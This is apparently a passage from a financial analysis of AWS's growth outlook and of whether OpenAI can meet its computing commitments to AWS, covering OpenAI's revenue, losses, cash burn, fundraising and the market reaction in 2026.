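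His boldest forecast was that AWS's sales would rise by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and pass $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. Existing contracts support only part of that growth. If fourth-quarter sales merely match the third quarter's, AWS would take in about $577 billion over the two years at 40% annual growth. Its backlog is almost exactly that large, but would supply only about $190 billion in that time if spread evenly over its average remaining life. AWS would have to earn the other two-thirds from customers who pay as they go or have yet to sign.

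Amazon's shares rallied sharply in July after its second-quarter results, according to S&P Global (2026), even though the company had just raised its spending plan by $20 billion. S&P Global said faster growth at AWS had given investors more confidence in the returns.

On October 29, Amazon reported even faster AWS growth and left its spending plan unchanged, but its shares fell. They first dropped 5% in after-hours trading, according to Herrera, and then more than 7%, according to *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (Bishop, 2026). The spending plan alone therefore cannot explain the fall.

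The twelve-month cash outflow had also grown since July, from $7.6 billion to $42.4 billion, and the businesses that help pay for AWS's expansion looked weaker. Advertising sales grew 12%, less than analysts expected, and Amazon's forecast for operating income in the holiday quarter was also below their estimates. Earnings were $1.89 a share instead of the expected $1.97. Some of this weakness came from Amazon moving its Prime Day sale into the second quarter, which took about four percentage points off the company's third-quarter growth.

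Alphabet, Google's parent company, had made investors nervous the day before by reporting slower growth and a larger cash outflow. Herrera wrote that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, and that any sign of a slowdown alarmed investors who feared a bubble.

Jassy answered that Amazon could afford the plan, which is credible for a company that generates $168 billion a year in cash from operations. The investors' stronger objection is about the return. Amazon is relying on contracts that run for eight or ten years to justify buying chips that last five or six, and two of the largest contracts are with companies that still need outside money to pay their bills.

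## Whether OpenAI can pay

When OpenAI signed with AWS in November 2025, it was losing money and had already promised to spend far more than it earned. The Associated Press counted more than $1 trillion in obligations for AI infrastructure, and Altman put the total at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13 billion, less than a hundredth of Altman's figure.

Skeptics worried that OpenAI had largely fixed bills but uncertain revenue. It could not yet afford the data centers its suppliers were building, and the suppliers might never earn the returns they were counting on. Altman dismissed this as "breathless concern" and replied that "revenue is growing steeply." He had a point about timing, because the bills would come due over many years. OpenAI's ability to pay would depend on how much it was earning when each group of machines entered service.

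### What the $1.4 trillion contained

The total mixed contracts to buy computing with looser plans. The table also includes two later deals.

| Supplier | Announced | Size | Term | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | March 2025 | Up to $11.9 billion (first contract) | About five years | Purchase contract |
| Oracle | 2025 | About $300 billion, according to press reports | About five years | Purchase contract |
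| Nvidia | September 2025 | At least 10 gigawatts | No end date | Letter of intent |
| AMD | October 2025 | Six gigawatts | Several generations of chips | Supply agreement, delivered in stages |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 gigawatts | Through 2029 | Term sheet |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion | No published schedule | Purchase commitment |
| AWS | November 2025 | $38 billion | Seven years | Purchase commitment |
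| AWS | February 2026 | $100 billion | Eight years | Purchase commitment |
| TensorWave | November 2026 | 457 megawatts, value undisclosed | Six years | Supply contract |

The four purchase deals from 2025 total about $600 billion, less than half of $1.4 trillion. Much of the rest was probably equipment that OpenAI planned to obtain but had not yet contracted to buy. A letter of intent or a term sheet records what two companies hope to do, usually before they sign a binding contract.

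Adding the chip deals to the cloud deals can also count the same machines twice. TensorWave, a small cloud company that uses only AMD's chips, will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity under OpenAI's existing partnership with AMD, according to *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026). That capacity is therefore part of both the AMD deal and a separate contract.

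OpenAI and the press have since published several other totals. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese summary of documents OpenAI gave its shareholders, gives the figure for the end of 2025. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) compares the February and July figures, and *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives the latest total.

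| Date | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Planned infrastructure, over about eight years |
| End of 2025 | $665 billion | Commitments to cloud companies, through 2030 |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Target for spending on computing, by 2030 |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | Forecast spending on computing and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |
| December 2026 | About $750 billion | Computing commitments, through 2030 |

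The $600 billion figure from February isn't directly comparable with the earlier $1.4 trillion, because it covers fewer years and leaves out looser plans. The rise to $856 billion may also be partly due to a change in definition, as Stan pointed out, because only the July figure explicitly includes infrastructure. The commitments are the best guide to what OpenAI owes, and they grew by about $85 billion in 2026 even though OpenAI was paying some of its bills.

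Most of the $665 billion did not appear on OpenAI's balance sheet, because companies generally do not record a debt for services they have not yet received. In mid-2026 OpenAI's suppliers were buying the machines. OpenAI itself had no borrowings and spent only $46 million a quarter on equipment and other lasting assets, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*.

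### Revenue and losses

In June 2026, the journalist Ed Zitron published OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the *Financial Times* verified them. The table's annual figures come from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The first-quarter figures come from 龙, and the third-quarter figures come from Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

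| | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.1 billion | $5.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.8 billion | $20.9 billion | $9.3 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $2.37 | $1.60 | $1.63 | $1.35 |

(OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was larger, at nearly $39 billion, but much of that came from an accounting adjustment linked to its conversion into a for-profit company.)

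Research is the main reason for the losses. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent $3.5 billion on serving its customers, mostly on inference, which left $2.2 billion of its revenue. It spent $8.6 billion on research and development. OpenAI could reduce its losses by training fewer models, but it would save much less if its contracts required it to pay for machines it left idle.

The losses also overstate how much cash OpenAI uses. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) reports that it used $8.5 billion in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, it used $3.7 billion. Part of the difference between that quarter's loss and its cash use is the more than $2.3 billion that employees were paid in shares. About $3.3 billion remains unexplained. Some of it may be bills that OpenAI had recorded but not yet paid, which would use up cash later.

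### Was revenue growing steeply?

Altman was right for most of the following year. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly triple that of a year earlier and almost 50% higher than in the previous quarter, according to *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026).

OpenAI's annualized revenue then stalled at about $50 billion between the end of September and the end of November, roughly 20% below the company's own forecast. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, took these figures from the *Wall Street Journal*, which blamed the stall partly on the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI responded that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. Advertising was still small, at an annualized $3 billion, according to 박 (2026),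 in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*.

The two flat months matter because OpenAI has told investors to expect $105 billion of revenue in 2027, though two months are too few to establish a trend. To meet that forecast, annualized revenue would have to grow from $50 billion by about 11% every month, reaching about $175 billion by December 2027. It grew faster in the third quarter of 2026, by 77%, or about 21% a month. Revenue for 2025 was also about 3.5 times that for 2024, equivalent to growth of roughly 11% a month, but from a much smaller base.

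OpenAI's losses have also kept growing in dollars while shrinking as a share of revenue. 杨 reported that its adjusted operating loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third. Revenue rose from about $6.7 billion to $10 billion between those quarters, so the loss grew from about $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion.

### The AWS bill compared with revenue

Spread evenly over eight years, OpenAI's $138 billion commitment to AWS comes to about $17 billion a year, or about half of the roughly $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2026. It is roughly a third of OpenAI's $50 billion in annualized revenue, but that figure projects recent sales over a full year and is not what OpenAI earned in 2026. Landymore (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI calculates annualized revenue from active subscriptions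 and a projection of how much customers will use its products.

Spreading the commitment evenly overstates the early bills and understates the later ones, because OpenAI's use of Trainium only begins to grow in 2027. The table uses the contract's average rates, and its last two rows assume that both parts of the commitment are running in full.

| | OpenAI's revenue | Payment to AWS | Share of revenue |
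|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $35 billion | $5.4 billion | 15% |
| A later year, at the revenue forecast for 2027 | $105 billion | $19.4 billion | 18% |
| A later year, at the revenue rate of November 2026 | $50 billion | $19.4 billion | 39% |

OpenAI could afford AWS if AWS were its only supplier. On this schedule it would pay AWS about $83 billion by the end of 2030, about a tenth of the $856 billion it expects to spend on computing and infrastructure. That total averages $171 billion a year, almost five times OpenAI's 2026 revenue.

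OpenAI plans to cover most of this through growth. It forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, according to Stan. If revenue grew at a steady rate from $105 billion in 2027 to that level, OpenAI would take in about $880 billion from 2026 through 2030. Computing and infrastructure would use nearly all of it, before salaries, marketing and Microsoft's share of revenue. OpenAI therefore expected its free cash flow for the five years to total negative $278 billion.

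The plan leaves little room for delay. If revenue stayed at $50 billion in 2027 and each later year's forecast revenue arrived a year late, OpenAI would take in about $300 billion less by the end of 2030. If its costs stayed the same, it would need about $580 billion from investors and lenders instead of $278 billion. In practice some costs would fall, since serving fewer customers takes less inference, but OpenAI would still owe whatever minimum payments its contracts require.

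### How long the cash will last

OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September 2026, up from $40 billion at the end of 2025. Most of the increase came from the $122 billion funding round that included Amazon's investment.

OpenAI is using this money faster than it had planned. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI expects to use $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and $40 billion in 2027. It had earlier forecast $25 billion for 2026 and $57 billion for 2027, so the two-year total has risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion. However, most of the extra spending in 2026 has already happened, while the lower forecast for 2027 depends on revenue tripling.

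If OpenAI had used about $30 billion by the end of September, it would need about $248 billion more by the end of 2030, based on its July forecast. The $130 billion would cover a little over half of that and last until about early 2029. OpenAI is therefore very likely to be able to pay AWS through 2027, even if revenue is lower than forecast. But most of the AWS contract falls after 2027, and even if its forecasts were correct, OpenAI would have to raise nearly $120 billion more to pay all its bills through 2030.

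### Raising more

Investors became more cautious in the fall. OpenAI cut the target for its new funding round from about $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. By early November it had secured about $11 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), and some investors had reduced their commitments. It also planned to approach wealthy individuals and family offices, which manage rich families' money. The round was still open in December.

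Even $1.25 trillion would be almost 50% above the $852 billion valuation at which Amazon invested, so investors had not abandoned OpenAI. But $20 billion would cover less than six months of OpenAI's expected cash use in 2026. Two investors also told the *Financial Times* that the company might have to go public at a lower valuation unless the mood improved.

OpenAI could also borrow, and it has no debt to repay first. But it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, according to Dina. It also owns few buildings or machines that it could offer lenders as security.

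The largest potential source of money is a public share sale. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for one, but it wrote that it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company," CBS News reported. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were then working on a listing that could have come in the fall, according to *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI later decided against listing in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026). In December its filing was still confidential and it was planning to list in 2027. It must make the filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

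Anthropic's public share sale in November raised $93.5 billion, according to Radar Digital. That is most of what OpenAI needs by 2030, so the public market could supply money on the scale OpenAI needs. But Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million, compared with OpenAI's $13.5 billion. An investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that their valuations should not be within 20% of each other.

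### The fall in AI shares

Reports about OpenAI's revenue contributed to several falls in AI shares that autumn. On October 8 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, well below the $68 billion given in earlier press reports. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 5.5% and Nvidia's 2.9%, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026).

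Investors were partly reacting to a change in definition. The $68 billion was gross revenue, which includes the share that OpenAI's partners keep, while the $50 billion was net revenue, which excludes it. If a customer pays a partner $100 for OpenAI's models and the partner keeps $30, gross revenue is $100 and net revenue is $70. OpenAI had not lost any business, but it can't use its partners' share to pay AWS, so investors had good reason to care about the lower figure.

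The report on December 4 was more serious because it showed that growth had stopped. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% and Nvidia's 8%, although Forlini also blamed a hearing the day before, at which senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive.

Falling share prices can make OpenAI's position worse. Dina reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026) that some investors cut their commitments during the October sell-off, while OpenAI was trying to close its funding round. Smaller suppliers also need outside money to build what OpenAI has ordered, and lenders become more careful as doubts about OpenAI grow.

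OpenAI signed another computing deal, with TensorWave, in mid-November, after revenue had stalled and while the funding round was still open. At the prices implied by OpenAI's two AWS deals, six years of 457 megawatts would cost between $17 billion and $27 billion. The company plans to deliver the first capacity in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. TensorWave raised just $350 million in its June funding round, so it will probably have to borrow heavily against OpenAI's promise to pay.

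### If OpenAI bought less than it promised

OpenAI could pay less or later than agreed without going bankrupt, for example by renegotiating the contract. If it did go bankrupt, US law would generally let it abandon the contract. AWS could then claim compensation, but it and the other creditors would have to share whatever money was left.

If OpenAI stopped paying at the end of 2028, about $21 billion would remain on the November agreement, assuming 300,000 GPUs at an average rate of $2.07 per GPU-hour. AWS's loss would depend mainly on how quickly it could rent the machines to someone else, and at what price.

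| New price per GPU-hour | Time to find new customers | AWS recovers by November 2032 | AWS loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.07 | Three months | $19.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| $1.50 | Six months | $13.1 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $0.75 | One year | $5.6 billion | $15.3 billion |

In the fall of 2026, while computing was still scarce, AWS could probably have roughly matched or beaten the result in the first row. Nvidia's GPUs are also easy to rent out again because most AI developers already have software for them.

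By December there were signs that the shortage might be easing. A headline in The Information referred to unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. By the end of 2028 the GPUs will also be two or three years old and competing with much faster ones. The lower prices in the table are more likely if OpenAI fails, because its other suppliers would be looking for new customers at the same time.

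The Trainium machines would be harder to rent to other customers, since fewer developers have adapted their models to the chip. Anthropic, which already uses Trainium heavily, is the obvious candidate. AWS could also use the chips itself to run the models it sells through Bedrock. Both options depend on demand for AI staying strong after one of the largest buyers of computing has cut back.

A shortfall would cost Amazon less if it came early. OpenAI's use of Trainium begins to grow only in 2027, so in December 2026 Amazon had probably not yet bought most of the chips for the two gigawatts. If OpenAI asked for less then, Amazon could order fewer chips and keep the land, buildings and power connections for other customers. By 2029 Amazon would probably own all the chips and have only a few years of their useful life left to earn back their cost.
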